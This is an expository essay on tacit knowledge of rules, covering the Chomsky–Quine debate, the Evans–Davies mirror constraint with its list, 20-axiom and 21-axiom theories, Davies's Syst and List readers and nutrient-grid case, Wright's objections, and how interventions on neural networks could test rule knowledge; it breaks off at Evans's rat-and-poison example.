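# Tacit knowledge of rules: the causal-systematicity criterion and its test in neural networks

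## Behaving in accord with a rule and knowing the rule

Tacit knowledge of a rule is knowledge that someone has and uses without being able to state the rule. Grammar is the usual example. Most adults speak their first language fluently and notice ungrammatical sentences at once, but few can state the rules of its grammar. Since the 1960s, linguists and philosophers have argued over whether speakers know these rules or whether the rules are only a convenient description of what speakers do. The same question now arises about artificial neural networks, which produce grammatical text and correct sums although no programmer wrote the rules of grammar or addition into them. The question is hard because many different sets of rules can fit the same behaviour.

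Two computer programs report whether a year between 1601 and 2000 is a leap year. The first looks up the year in a list of all 400 years, each marked "yes" or "no". The second works out the answer by checking whether the year is divisible by 4 and, if it is also divisible by 100, whether it is divisible by 400. The programs give the same answer for all 400 years, yet it is natural to think that only the second has the rule for leap years in it. Whatever makes this true cannot be their answers, which are the same, or an ability to state the rule, which neither program has. The programs would differ on the year 2400, which is not in the first program's list, but adding it to the list would remove that difference.

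A third program counts a year as a leap year if 16 divides it, or if 4 divides it and 25 does not. This gives the same result as the second program for every year. For example, 1900 fails because 25 divides it and 16 does not, and 2000 passes because 16 divides it. Philosophers call two sets of rules *extensionally equivalent* when they yield the same results for every case. The two programs use different rules, but nobody could tell which program was which from a record of their answers, however long.

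### Chomsky's claim and Quine's challenge

In *Aspects of the Theory of Syntax* (1965), the linguist Noam Chomsky claimed that every speaker of a language has "mastered and internalized a generative grammar". A generative grammar is a system of rules that explicitly assigns each sentence a structural description, which is an analysis of how its parts fit together. A language has no longest sentence, but a speaker's brain is finite, so the rules must be finite in number and able to apply repeatedly to their own results.

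Chomsky thought that most of this grammar lies beyond even potential consciousness, and that what speakers report about their own knowledge may be wrong. He compared this with vision. A theory of vision has to explain what a person sees, and the person's own account of how they see it is at best evidence. The blog post *'I' before 'E'* (2012) gives an example from language. English speakers who hear "Was the guest who fed waffles fed the parking meter?" take it as an absurd question about someone being fed a parking meter. They cannot hear it as the sensible question of whether a guest who was fed waffles then fed the meter. Hardly any of them could say what rules out the sensible reading.

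Chomsky called a speaker's knowledge of a language *competence* and the use of language in concrete situations *performance*. Real speech is full of false starts and changes of plan, so linguists have to infer the underlying system from it. He also wrote that a grammar is not a model of a speaker or a hearer. It can provide a derivation of a sentence (a series of rule applications that ends in that sentence) without specifying how a person would construct that derivation. Chomsky did expect a reasonable model of language use to include the grammar as a basic component. But if the grammar does not describe the steps a speaker goes through, it is less clear what fact about the speaker makes this grammar, rather than an equivalent one, the speaker's own.

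In *Methodological Reflections on Current Linguistic Theory*, the philosopher W. V. Quine (1970) distinguished rules that fit behaviour from rules that guide it. He imagined two extensionally equivalent systems of English grammar, one on the old Latin model and one streamlined by the linguist Otto Jespersen. Boys at one Danish school learn English by the first system, boys at another learn it by the second, and they all end up sounding alike. Both systems *fit* the behaviour of all the boys, because both describe it truly, but each *guides* only the boys who learned it. For Quine, guiding is "a matter of cause and effect", and a rule guides people only if they know it and can state it. On this account, both systems also fit native speakers of English, but neither guides them.

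Chomsky's claim requires something in between, a rule that guides speakers even though they cannot state it. Quine accepted part of this. He agreed that speakers must have some recursive habit, conscious or not, for building sentences, since nobody learns each sentence of English separately. But he thought it was a further, nontrivial claim that speakers unconsciously prefer one system of rules to another, equally unconscious system that allows exactly the same sentences.

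Quine argued that the claim that speakers unconsciously prefer one grammar has content only if that grammar has rivals of comparable simplicity. If every rival were too complicated to consider, grammarians could settle for the simplest rules that cover the sentences, as they always had, and talk of unconscious preference would add nothing. Experience with alternative axiom systems in mathematics suggested to him that comparably simple rivals do exist, and the two leap-year rules are a small example.

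Suppose that one grammar divides a sentence ABC into AB and C, while an equivalent grammar divides it into A and BC. Asking native speakers which division is the real one doesn't help, because the investigator does not yet know what the question means. Quine called this an "oddly warped circle". He thought that evidence for one grammar over the other would have to come from further dispositions to behave, such as a readiness to accept certain transformations of a sentence, or certain inferences from it, and not others. A further difficulty, which Quine did not raise, is that these dispositions are themselves more behaviour for a grammar to fit, and two grammars may be equivalent over the enlarged body of data as well. The success of linguistics does not settle the matter either, since a grammarian can use trees and hidden structures to describe a language compactly without believing that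 speakers have them in mind. Quine nevertheless allowed that inquiry might convince him of the doctrine, given clearer criteria.

The philosopher David Lewis shared the doubt. *‘I’ before ‘E’* quotes him as knowing of "no promising way to make objective sense" of the statement that a population uses one grammar and not another that generates the same language. The post responds with an example of two machines. One might compute |x − 1| by subtracting 1 and dropping any minus sign, and the other might compute +√(x² − 2x + 1). For x = 3, the first subtracts 1 to get 2, while the second computes 9 − 6 + 1 = 4 and takes the square root, also getting 2. The outputs agree for every real number, yet it plainly makes sense to say that a given machine uses the first procedure. That seems right, and it removes the worry that the distinction is meaningless, but it does not yet provide a test for people,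 whose procedures nobody wrote.

Other philosophers proposed criteria for tacit knowledge. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge of Language*, Jerry Fodor proposed in 1968 that if the best simulation of an organism's behaviour goes through a certain series of steps, the organism tacitly knows those steps, on the principle that like effects have like causes. The leap-year programs are a problem for that principle because they have the same effects but three different causes. Requiring the best simulation to match the inner process as well would mean discovering that process first. Thomas Nagel suggested in 1969 that speakers have tacit knowledge of a rule if they would recognise it "from the inside" as their own when they saw it clearly stated. This test relies on speakers' own reports, and Stephen Stich doubted that speakers could recognise rules as abstract as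 those that linguists write.

Quine weakened his position by defining guidance by cause and effect and then confining it to rules that people can state, which is a different condition. The division by 100 is among the causes of the second program's answer for 1900, even though that program cannot state anything. If we drop the condition that people can state the rule, all that remains of Quine's challenge is the demand for a criterion for guidance. The philosophers Gareth Evans and Martin Davies later tried to provide one by looking to the structure of the causes inside the speaker.

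Chomsky himself came to appeal to mechanisms in the brain. Balcarras (2023), in *Functionalism and tacit knowledge of grammar*, cites a case Chomsky imagined in 1986, where scientists find neural mechanisms that correspond to the principles of one grammar but not to those of an equivalent one. Balcarras grants that such a discovery is a matter for science, but asks what "correspond" means. A common answer is that to "cognize" a grammar (Chomsky's later replacement for "know") is to be in a computational brain state with a certain causal role, such as leading the speaker to understand each sentence as the grammar interprets it. Balcarras argues that this answer cannot single out one grammar.

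Suppose that a relation N, holding between a speaker and a grammar G, plays the required role. We can pair G with a different grammar G′ that generates the same sentences with the same meanings, and pair off all other grammars in the same way. We can then define a second relation, N\*, which a speaker bears to a grammar exactly when the speaker bears N to that grammar's partner. The speaker therefore bears N\* to G′. N\* and G′ also play the required role, because the two grammars lead to the same understanding of the same sentences. Requiring the grammars to agree about phrases as well as whole sentences does not help much. They might differ only over phrases of 100,000 words or more, which no speaker could ever use, with one grammar giving such a phrase the meaning of "the cat". Balcarras concludes that either cognizing a grammar does not fix what a speaker's expressions mean, or cognizing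 is not a state of this functional kind. He leans towards the first option without claiming to have established it.

We need a reason to reject N\*, even though it may well seem like a trick, a relation that nobody would pick out except by relabelling another. A definition that mentions only the speaker's understanding of sentences and phrases gives no grounds for rejecting it, but one that also specified how parts of the inner state must correspond to separate rules might.

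### Conformity, explicit knowledge and tacit knowledge

Much confusion in this area comes from using "follows the rule" for several different things. *Conformity* to a rule is behaviour that fits the rule, whatever produces it. *Explicit knowledge* is knowledge that the knower can state when asked. *Tacit knowledge* of a rule, as Evans and Davies use the term, is an internal state or mechanism that is a common cause of all the transitions from input to output that the rule covers. The knower need not be able to state the rule or have a statement of it stored internally.

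A system can conform to a rule without tacitly knowing it. The program with the list conforms perfectly to the leap-year rule, and a falling stone conforms to the law of falling bodies. In the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, a cyclist rounding a corner moves as certain complicated equations describe, without needing to know them. The rule accurately describes the behavior in each case, but saying that someone knows a rule also offers an explanation of what they do. A chess player who follows the rule for bishops moves them diagonally partly because of that rule, whereas the equations play no part in keeping the cyclist upright.

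This is also why the burden of proof falls on those who believe in tacit knowledge. People who know something in the ordinary way have usually thought of it, will assert it if they are asked and are honest, and can at least understand a sentence that expresses it. Speakers rarely meet these conditions for the rules of their grammar. Without a further argument, the simpler hypothesis is that the rules merely describe what speakers do.

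A speaker can also know a rule without always conforming to it. A tired speaker who loses track of a long sentence may make the verb agree with the wrong noun without having forgotten how agreement works. Chomsky's distinction between competence and performance allows for such errors. Similarly, the second program would still contain its rule if a faulty screen garbled its answers. But if defenders of tacit knowledge could attribute every error to performance, no behaviour could count against the claim that a speaker knows a rule. They need independent evidence that something else caused the errors, for instance that the errors become more frequent as sentences get longer and disappear when the speaker has time to work on paper.

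A person can also have explicit knowledge of a rule without tacit knowledge of it, or the reverse. Native speakers may have only tacit knowledge of their language's rules. Quine's schoolboys might end up with only explicit knowledge. A man who can still recite Jespersen's rules at forty may by then produce his English by quite different means, much as a child learns to cycle with training wheels and later rides without them. Quine assumed that the rules the boys had learned went on guiding them, but their ability to state the rules would not show that.

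The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi (1962), in *Tacit Knowing*, used "tacit" more broadly, for what people know but cannot tell, such as how they balance on a bicycle or recognise a face. In both cases they rely on particulars while attending to the whole. The Evans–Davies sense concerns particular rules and the causes inside the knower, and does not depend on what the knower attends to or could put into words.

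### Neural networks and interventions

An artificial neural network consists of simple *units*, usually in layers, each of which has a numerical *activation*. Connections run from units in one layer to units in the next, and each connection has a *weight*, a number that fixes how strongly the first unit raises or lowers the activation of the second. A typical unit computes

a = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

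where the x's are the incoming activations, the w's are the weights on their connections, b is a constant and f is some simple function, for example one that turns negative numbers into zero. Activations change with every input. Weights normally stay fixed once training is over.

*Training* is the process that sets the weights. It usually starts from random values, compares the network's outputs with the desired outputs on many examples, and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. The error depends only on the outputs, so a setting of the weights that works like a list and one that works like a rule have the same error if their outputs on the examples agree. Quine's problem therefore also arises for networks, but here an investigator can read every weight and activation.

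In a *distributed representation*, each item is a pattern of activation over many units, and each unit takes part in the patterns for many items. There may therefore be no single unit for "plural" or for "carry the one", whereas the second program has a single line for division by 100.

Most current large language models are *transformers*, networks that process text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. An *embedding* first turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, most of which have two parts. *Attention* carries information between positions in the text. For each token, it computes how much to draw on each earlier token, so the position just before a verb can take up information about the subject several words back. The *MLP* (multilayer perceptron) is a small network of the ordinary kind described above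 that works on each position separately. Each part adds its result to the vector at that position, and the model uses the last vector to compute a probability for every possible next token.

An *intervention* is a deliberate change to a network's activations or weights, made to see how the output changes. The leap-year programs show why interventions can be useful. Deleting the second program's exception for years divisible by 100 makes its answers for 1700, 1800 and 1900 all wrong, whereas changing one entry in the first program's list makes only one answer wrong. A trained network has no program text to consult, so the experimenter must first work out which of its many activations or weights to change.

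## The Evans–Davies criterion: causes that mirror derivations

Gareth Evans answered Quine's demand for a criterion in 1981, using a language with only 100 sentences. It has ten names (a, b, c and so on) and ten predicates (F, G, H and so on), and every sentence is a name followed by a predicate. The name a refers to John and b to Harry, while F means "is bald" and G means "is happy". So aF means that John is bald, and bG means that Harry is happy.

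A *theory of meaning* for a language consists of axioms, or basic statements, from which one can derive what each sentence means. Such theories usually give the meaning of a sentence by stating the conditions under which it is true. At least three theories give the same results for all 100 sentences of Evans's language.

### Three theories of one language

The *list theory* has 100 axioms, one for each sentence. Three of them are:

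- aF is true if and only if John is bald.
- aG is true if and only if John is happy.
- bF is true if and only if Harry is bald.

There is nothing to derive here, since each result is already an axiom.

The *20-axiom theory* has one axiom for each name and one for each predicate, such as:

- a refers to John.
- A name followed by F is true if and only if the thing that the name refers to is bald.

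Deriving the result for aF now takes two axioms. By the axiom for F, aF is true if and only if the thing that a refers to is bald. By the axiom for a, a refers to John. So aF is true if and only if John is bald.

The *21-axiom theory* has simpler axioms for predicates and adds a separate rule of combination:

- a refers to John.
- F applies to a thing if and only if that thing is bald.
- A name followed by a predicate is true if and only if the predicate applies to the thing that the name refers to.

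This time, deriving the result for aF takes three axioms. By the rule of combination, aF is true if and only if F applies to the thing a refers to. That thing is John, by the axiom for a, and F applies to John if and only if John is bald, by the axiom for F.

The derivations work the same way for any other name and predicate, so both shorter theories yield all 100 results of the list theory. The 20-axiom theory needs no separate rule of combination because each of its ten predicate axioms in effect repeats that rule by covering what happens when a name comes before the predicate.

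| | List theory | 20-axiom theory | 21-axiom theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Axioms needed to derive one result | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Results that depend on one axiom | 1 | 10 | 10 for a name or predicate, 100 for the rule of combination |

Someone who understands every sentence of the language therefore conforms to all three theories, so asking them what the sentences mean will not show which of the theories, if any, they tacitly know.

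### From dispositions to the mirror constraint

Evans proposed that to know a theory of meaning tacitly is to have a set of dispositions, one for each expression that has its own axiom. Wright (1986) spells out these dispositions in *How Can the Theory of Meaning be a Philosophical Project?* A speaker tacitly knows that the name a refers to John if, on hearing a followed by any predicate whose meaning they tacitly know, they are disposed to judge that the sentence is true if and only if the predicate's meaning holds of John. Tacit knowledge of the predicate F, which means "is bald", is a matching disposition that covers every name the speaker knows. Together, the two dispositions lead the speaker to take aF to mean that John is bald.

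This does not yet separate the theories. *Interpreting Images*, a chapter on how people understand pictures and sentences, explains that in an undemanding sense of "disposition", someone who has memorised the list also has the disposition for a. They will judge correctly that aF is about John being bald, that aG is about John being happy, and so on for the other eight predicates. In this sense, anyone who knows the list has all the dispositions that the 20-axiom theory attributes to people.

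Evans therefore said that he meant dispositions in a "full-blooded" sense. To ascribe a full-blooded disposition is to claim that a single underlying state causes the whole pattern of behaviour. Ten lamps may all come on at dusk because one switch controls them, or because each has its own timer. They have a full-blooded disposition to come on together only if they share a switch.

Tacit knowledge of the words in Evans's language then requires twenty states, one for each name and predicate. Each state helps to cause the speaker's responses to the ten sentences that contain its word, so two states help to cause the response to any one sentence. The state for a helps to cause the responses to aF, aG, aH and so on, and the state for F helps to cause the responses to aF, bF, cF and so on. A speaker who tacitly knows the list theory instead has 100 states, each of which causes the response to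 one sentence.

Evans proposes twenty states, which fits the 20-axiom theory better than the 21-axiom theory. Wright, who presents the proposal as an account of the 21-axiom theory, asks why it mentions only twenty. It does so because a speaker with the twenty dispositions already knows how to combine a name with a predicate, so a twenty-first state would add nothing. Wright counts this against Evans, since the 21-axiom theory can't do without the rule of combination. A speaker whose causal structure matched that theory would have twenty-one states. Each response would depend on the state for the name, the state for the predicate and the state for the rule of combination, and this last state would contribute to all 100 responses.

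Evans's definitions also apply only to languages of names and predicates, and they define tacit knowledge of names in terms of tacit knowledge of predicates and vice versa, which Wright suspected was circular. In 1987 Martin Davies gave a general condition that avoids both difficulties. If the axioms needed to derive the results for some sentences are enough to derive the result for a further sentence, then the states that cause the speaker's responses to the original sentences must be enough to cause the response to the further one.

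For example, in the 20-axiom theory, the derivations for aG and bF use the axioms for a, b, F and G, and those four axioms are also enough to derive the results for aF and bG. So a speaker tacitly knows the 20-axiom theory only if whatever causes them to understand "John is happy" and "Harry is bald" is also enough for them to understand "John is bald" and "Harry is happy". If the speaker had a separate state for each sentence, the states for aG and bF would not help the speaker understand aF.

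A *derivational common factor* is an axiom that appears in the derivations of several results. A *causal common factor* is a single state or mechanism that helps to cause several transitions from input to output. Davies's *mirror constraint* requires causal common factors to match derivational common factors. The constraint can apply to any set of rules and any system whose behaviour fits them, because it isn't specific to names, predicates or language. The philosopher Heal (1994) called Davies's version "the best account that we currently have of the matter".

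The match between derivations and causes has to hold in both directions. *Interpreting Images* requires only that shared axioms correspond to shared causes. No two axioms of the list theory together yield a result for a third sentence, so this condition does not constrain the speaker's causes, and everyone who understood the 100 sentences would tacitly know the list theory. To rule out the list theory, we also have to require that when the derivations share no axiom, the responses share no cause.

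That requirement is too strict as it stands, because being awake helps cause all 100 responses in any speaker. The criterion needs a way to specify which shared causes count, and Davies later supplied one.

### Syst and List

Davies's other main example is reading aloud. The words are three-letter strings with five possible letters in each position, which gives 5 × 5 × 5 = 125 strings. Each letter has a fixed sound in each position, so there are fifteen letter-sound rules. Each rule covers 25 strings; an initial B, for example, can be followed by any of five middle letters and any of five final letters. Reading any one string takes three rules. Since the strings need not mean anything, the example avoids questions about meaning and works as well for a machine as for a person.

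Two readers, Syst and List, pronounce all 125 strings correctly. Syst has fifteen mechanisms, one for each rule, and reads BAM by using the mechanisms for initial B, middle A and final M. List has 125 separate mechanisms, each connecting one whole string to one whole pronunciation. Both readers start their pronunciation of every string that begins with B with a *b* sound, but only Syst uses the same mechanism to produce that sound every time. A process has *causal systematicity*, relative to a given pattern, when all the transitions that fit the pattern share a causal common factor. Syst's reading is causally systematic relative to the fifteen rules, and List's is not.

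The difference shows up when the readers learn new strings. Suppose that each has learned only BAM and DEN. Syst now has six of its mechanisms, for two letters in each position, so it can read 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 strings, including six that it has not learned: BAN, BEM, BEN, DAM, DAN and DEM. List can read only BAM and DEN. If each example has a new letter in every position, Syst can read all 125 strings after learning five, while List has to learn all 125.

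Damage also affects Syst and List differently. If Syst loses the mechanism for initial B, it can no longer read any of the 25 strings that begin with B, though it can still pronounce their last two letters. If one of List's mechanisms is lost, List loses only one string. If the pronunciation of initial B changes from *b* to *p*, changing one mechanism corrects all 25 strings in Syst, but correcting BAM in List leaves the other 24 unchanged.

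Some readers fall between these extremes. One might treat the first two letters as a unit, with 25 rules for pairs such as BA and DE and five rules for final letters. These thirty rules also give the right pronunciation for all 125 strings. After learning BAM and DEN, this reader could also read BAN and DEM, but not the other four. Another reader might treat the last two letters as a unit, with rules for B, D, AM and EN, and could then read BEN and DAM instead.

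These two readers resemble Quine's two grammars, one of which groups A with B and the other B with C. On the Evans–Davies account, which division is real depends on whether a single mechanism handles AB wherever it occurs or a single mechanism handles BC. This is a fact about causes, and testing the readers on new strings can help us discover it, but it holds even if nobody tests them.

The intermediate readers also show that a process is systematic only relative to particular rules. The reader with rules for BA and DE treats final letters systematically, since one mechanism handles M in all 25 strings that end with it. It does not treat initial B systematically, because BA, BE and the other three pairs beginning with B each have their own mechanism. A real speaker or a trained network might likewise know some rules of a grammar tacitly and merely conform to others.

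### Stored rules and wired-in rules

An engineer could build Syst with or without written rules. In one design, its memory has fifteen written entries, such as "initial B: make a *b* sound", and a general-purpose device looks up the three entries it needs for each string and carries them out. The other design replaces the written entries with fifteen circuits, and the circuit for initial B responds to that letter by producing that sound. Both designs satisfy the mirror constraint, because in each of them a single entry or circuit helps to cause the right sound in all 25 strings that begin with B.

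Some rules have to be wired into a mechanism, so that it responds as they require without looking them up. The device that looks up the entries must itself behave regularly, for instance by finding the entry that matches the letter in front of it. If it needed a further entry to tell it how to use entries, it would need another to tell it how to use that one, and so on without end.

Storing a statement of the rule is also not enough for tacit knowledge of it. Suppose a reader has 125 separate mechanisms, and each of the 25 mechanisms for strings beginning with B has its own copy of the entry for initial B. The system then contains the rule 25 times, but no copy helps to cause more than one response, and changing the copy for BAM does not affect the other 24. By the Evans–Davies criterion, this reader does not tacitly know the rule. A single statement stored in memory would not count either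 if it did not affect how the system reads, just as the man who can recite Jespersen's grammar may no longer use it to speak.

By this criterion, a neural network could tacitly know a rule that isn't written anywhere in its weights. For example, a set of connections might be the common cause of subject–verb agreement across many sentences.

The criterion doesn't require a statement of the rule, but it depends on more than behaviour. It describes a system at a level between two of the three that the neuroscientist David Marr distinguished for explaining systems that process information. Marr's level 1 specifies what function the system computes and why, level 2 specifies the representations and the algorithm (the step-by-step procedure) with which it computes that function, and level 3 specifies the physical machinery. In 1986 the philosopher Christopher Peacocke added a "level 1.5", which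 specifies the information that the algorithm draws on without specifying the algorithm itself. Tacit knowledge, as Evans and Davies understand it, belongs at this level.

The leap-year programs show how two programs can be alike at one level and differ at another. The program that checks divisibility by 4, 100 and 400 and the program that uses 16, 4 and 25 compute the same function, so they are alike at level 1. They draw on different facts about years, so they differ at level 1.5. A version of the first program that checks 400 first and 4 last draws on the same facts in a different order, so it differs from the original only at level 2. Similarly, Syst might pronounce a string from left to right, or work out all three sounds at once, and still have the same fifteen rules.

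A speaker can therefore tacitly know a grammar even if, as Chomsky held, the grammar does not describe the steps by which the speaker produces a sentence. On the Evans–Davies account, the order of those steps can differ from the order of the derivation, but responses must depend on a common cause when their derivations share a rule.

### A list that breaks down like a rule

Causes inside a speaker's head are hard to observe, so Evans suggested two kinds of behavioural evidence for them. One is that people who have heard a word in some sentences come to understand it in sentences they have not yet heard. The other is that when people lose their understanding of a sentence through forgetting, disease or injury, they tend to lose their understanding of all the sentences that share one or both of its words at the same time. Evans thought a satisfactory account of the speaker's nervous system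 would be decisive. Wright thought this had the order wrong, because we would use the evidence from learning and loss to decide which account of the nervous system to accept.

Generalising to new cases is good evidence that something systematic happened during learning, but weaker evidence about how the person or machine produces answers afterwards. A child might hear BAM and DEN, work out the six further strings by rule, store all eight pronunciations one by one, and then forget the rules. From then on, the child would read each string by recalling its stored pronunciation. Similarly, whoever typed the list of 400 years into the first leap-year program probably worked it out using the usual rule, but that doesn't put the rule in the program.

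Loss looks like better evidence because it concerns the system as it is now. Suppose a speaker of Evans's language stops understanding exactly ten of the 100 sentences, and all ten contain the name a. There are about 17 trillion ways to lose ten sentences from a list of 100, and only twenty of them remove exactly the sentences that share a word. If losses from a list were random, we would almost never see this pattern, whereas a speaker with one state for each word would show it whenever one of those states failed.

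But losses from a list need not be random. Davies imagined a speaker whose brain stores the list theory explicitly, with each of the 100 axioms in its own compartment. By coincidence, the compartments form a 10-by-10 grid, in which axioms for sentences with the same name share a row and axioms for sentences with the same predicate share a column. Each compartment needs two nutrients to keep its contents, one flowing along the rows and the other down the columns.

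If the flow stops in the row for a, the speaker loses all ten sentences about John (aF, aG, aH and so on). If it stops in the column for F, the speaker loses the ten sentences about being bald. The speaker's understanding therefore breaks down as though there were a separate state for each word, even though the speaker has a list.

The grid also matches Evans's numbers. It has twenty supply lines, one for each row and one for each column. Two lines help to cause the speaker's response to each sentence, since that sentence's compartment would be empty without them. Each line helps to cause the responses to ten sentences.

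The speaker also seems to meet Davies's general condition. According to *Interpreting Images*, the causes of the speaker's understanding of "Harry is sad" and "John is happy" include an open row for "Harry" and an open column for "is happy", and these are enough for the speaker to understand "Harry is happy". One could object that they are not quite enough, because the compartment for "Harry is happy" must also contain the right axiom, which the supply lines did not put there. The objection is good, but it distinguishes the axiom from the nutrients, and the condition as it stood did not. A compartment needs both, but the condition concerned only which states were enough to cause the response.

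The nutrients affect whether the speaker understands a sentence about John, but not what the speaker takes it to mean. If the compartment for aF had an axiom on which the sentence was about Napoleon, the same nutrients would preserve that axiom equally well. Davies concluded that the shared cause must be sensitive to the information stored. This requirement also rules out being awake, which keeps a speaker's whole language available but does not affect the meaning of any particular word.

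### Revising a rule

To make the criterion sensitive to information, Davies added a requirement about revision. If a speaker changes their mind about what one sentence means, the states behind that judgement must also explain corresponding changes in the speaker's judgements about related sentences. Suppose a speaker learns that aF means that John is tall, because F means "is tall" and not "is bald". If the speaker has a single state for F, changing that state changes what the speaker takes all ten sentences containing F to mean. In the speaker with the nutrient grid, changing the compartment for aF leaves the other nine as they were. The grid therefore fails the revision requirement, even though it breaks down in the same way as the 20-axiom theory would.

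The supply lines may be common causes, but revision does not work through them. So the requirement implies that this speaker tacitly knows only the list theory, which is intuitively right.

Revision can also distinguish the 20-axiom theory from the 21-axiom theory, a use of it that Thornton (2020) credits to Davies in *Tacit knowledge of theories of meaning?*. Learning can't distinguish them, because both theories predict that a speaker who has met a name in one sentence and a predicate in another can understand the two together. Loss helps only slightly more. A speaker who lost the rule of combination would lose all 100 sentences, but many injuries not specific to that rule would have the same effect.

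Suppose people start to use the sentences of Evans's language to talk about the past, so that aF means that John *was* bald and bG means that Harry *was* happy. A speaker whose causal structure matches the 21-axiom theory can adjust by changing only the state for the rule of combination, which alters the meaning of all 100 sentences. A speaker whose causal structure matches the 20-axiom theory has no such state. The state for each predicate includes its own version of how to combine with a name, so this speaker needs ten separate changes.

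An experimenter could let the speaker hear the new use with only three of the predicates, and then test the other seven. In a speaker with twenty states, the change should affect only the thirty sentences with those three predicates. If all 100 sentences change at once, this is evidence that the speaker has a separate state for the rule of combination.

If the change does not spread, this is weaker evidence against the 21-axiom theory, since a speaker with that rule might revise the three predicates instead. The experimenter would also have to rule out that the speaker noticed the trend and consciously worked out the rest, as anyone might with a list in front of them. These difficulties arise because we can only offer a speaker new evidence and see how the speaker responds. Someone who could change one inner state directly, as experimenters can in a neural network, would avoid them.

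Thornton doubts that revision solves the problem raised by the nutrient case. Revision ties the theory more closely to the causes than loss did, but it is still a pattern of causes and effects, and Thornton asks why another version of the nutrient story could not reproduce this pattern too.

Thornton does not describe one, but we can easily construct one by adding a copying device to the grid. Whenever the word "bald" changes to "tall" in one compartment, the device makes the same change in the other nine compartments of that column, and it does the same for names along the rows. The nutrients cause this speaker to lose sentences in rows and columns, and the copying device causes the speaker to revise them in the same pattern. Yet when the speaker hears aF, the answer still comes from an axiom about aF alone.

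Davies could reply that no single part of this grid both helps to cause the speaker's answers and carries the revisions. The supply lines do only the first, and the copying device, which is inactive when the speaker answers, does only the second. In a speaker who tacitly knows the 20-axiom theory, one state for F does both. We could therefore require that the *same* state help to cause the ten responses and determine what they are about.

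This would exclude the grid, and we can explain the requirement without mentioning information. If we replaced the state for F with a duplicate of the state for G, the speaker would take all ten F sentences to be about happiness. But if we swapped the supply lines for the two columns, or swapped two identical copying devices, every sentence would keep its old meaning.

The reply probably distinguishes the three theories, but it doesn't fully answer Thornton, who wants to know what makes a process informational and not merely causal. Davies gave no complete account of information, and Thornton doubts that he could. Replacing one state with another shows that the state for F determines how the speaker responds to ten sentences. A critic can accept this and still deny that the state contains the information that F means "is bald", or that having the state amounts to knowing anything.

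## The objection that mirrored causes are not knowledge of meaning

On the Evans–Davies account, a speaker tacitly knows a theory of meaning if the causes of the speaker's responses mirror the theory's derivations. There are two doubts about this, and answering one need not answer the other. The first is whether a structure of causes has anything to do with *meaning*, since we might describe it just as well without mentioning what any word refers to. The second is whether a state with the right causes and effects amounts to *knowledge*.

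### Wright's supplemented list

The doubt about meaning comes from Wright, who agreed that evidence about learning and loss would be significant but denied that it favours a theory with axioms for separate words. His argument goes roughly like this:

1. A theory of meaning has to yield the meaning of every whole sentence. The list theory does this for Evans's 100 sentences.
2. Evans also wants the theory to reflect the causal structure behind the speaker's understanding.
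3. We can describe that structure without mentioning meaning, in claims such as "a single brain state helps to explain the speaker's competence with every sentence that contains a".
4. The list theory plus twenty claims of this kind therefore meets both of Evans's requirements.
5. So Evans's evidence gives us no reason to prefer a theory whose axioms concern what names refer to and what predicates apply to.

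A neurologist who did not understand the language could in principle establish all twenty claims. They would only need to recognize "a" as a sound or a mark on paper, without knowing that it refers to John.

Wright thought that the lack of a twenty-first state, for the rule of combination, supported this argument. If the axioms only described dispositions, the rule would be redundant, but the 21-axiom theory cannot do without it. Wright concluded that Evans had not satisfactorily explained what the axioms are about.

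Davies asks in the title of his 1987 paper on tacit knowledge whether a five percent difference can matter, referring to the difference between twenty axioms and twenty-one. Under the mirror constraint it can, because a speaker with a separate state for combination can revise that state alone, which a speaker with only twenty states cannot do. The rule of combination therefore describes something that only some possible speakers have.

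Davies's nutrient case suggests a different answer to the supplemented list. Wright's twenty claims are all true of the speaker in that case, because the supply line for *a* helps to explain the speaker's competence with every sentence that contains *a*. But this speaker has only a list and does not tacitly know the 20-axiom theory. The supplemented list can therefore be true of someone whether or not they tacitly know the theory, so it leaves out the difference Evans wanted to describe.

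To restore the difference, Wright would have to add that the state for "a" makes ten sentences be about John. The supplemented list would then be hard to distinguish from a theory with the axiom "a refers to John".

Wright could insist that even the addition concerns only the speaker's judgements about whole sentences and does not use the word "refers". Miller (1997), in *Tacit Knowledge*, defends the mirror constraint against Wright. According to *Tacit knowledge of theories of meaning?*, Miller replies that if we judge a theory by whether it yields the right meanings, it is a theory of meaning, whatever its axioms state. That seems right, and it makes the choice between "refers to John" and "makes ten sentences be about John" largely a choice of words. Wright's argument does succeed against the weaker position that shared causes are enough by themselves, which Evans's original formulation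 came close to.

### Wright's alternative: the homing pigeon

Wright also thought that Evans's account did not fit the way philosophers construct theories of meaning. They work mostly from shared intuitions about what sentences mean, and they sort words into kinds much as the logician Gottlob Frege did. If their axioms described dispositions in Evans's sense, philosophers would first need to know which new sentences learners understand after which examples, and which sentences people stop understanding at the same time. They would need such data even to decide what the kinds of words were, but they had mostly not used any.

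Wright's alternative was to treat a speaker as a biologist might treat a homing pigeon. To explain how pigeons find their way home from unfamiliar places, we could first write a computer program. Its input would be whatever a pigeon can sense at the place of release, and its output would be an instruction about what to fly towards. We could then work out how a physical device might run the program, and then investigate whether pigeons are such devices, without supposing that they believe the program.

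On this view, the job of philosophers of language is to write the program by finding a theory that takes a description of any sentence and yields its meaning. They can do this without experiments. Wright added that the theory must have finitely many axioms, because we do not understand how anyone could build a computer that contained infinitely many independent items of information. He also held that some states of the speaker must embody the information in the axioms, but he saw no reason why each axiom should correspond to exactly one state.

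Miller argues that this proposal presupposes the mirror constraint. All three theories of Evans's language are finite and yield the right meanings, so any of them could serve as the program. If correct output were enough for a speaker to embody a theory, every speaker would embody all three. If it is not enough, something more must be true of a speaker who embodies the 20-axiom theory. The obvious further requirement is that whatever embodies "a refers to John" must be at work whenever a derivation uses that axiom, which is the mirror constraint. Wright himself said that the idea of embodying information urgently needed clarification.

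Wright may still be right that axioms and states need not match one to one. Four circuits working together could embody a single axiom, and Davies could accept this as long as the same four worked together for all ten sentences. But if a different circuit handled each sentence, the speaker would only have a list of what each sentence means.

### The rat and the poison

The doubt that tacit knowledge is really knowledge begins with Evans, who did not think it was a kind of belief. His example was a rat that avoids a food that once made it ill. We might casually say that the rat believes the food is poisonous, but this only means that the food made the rat ill and the rat now avoids it.

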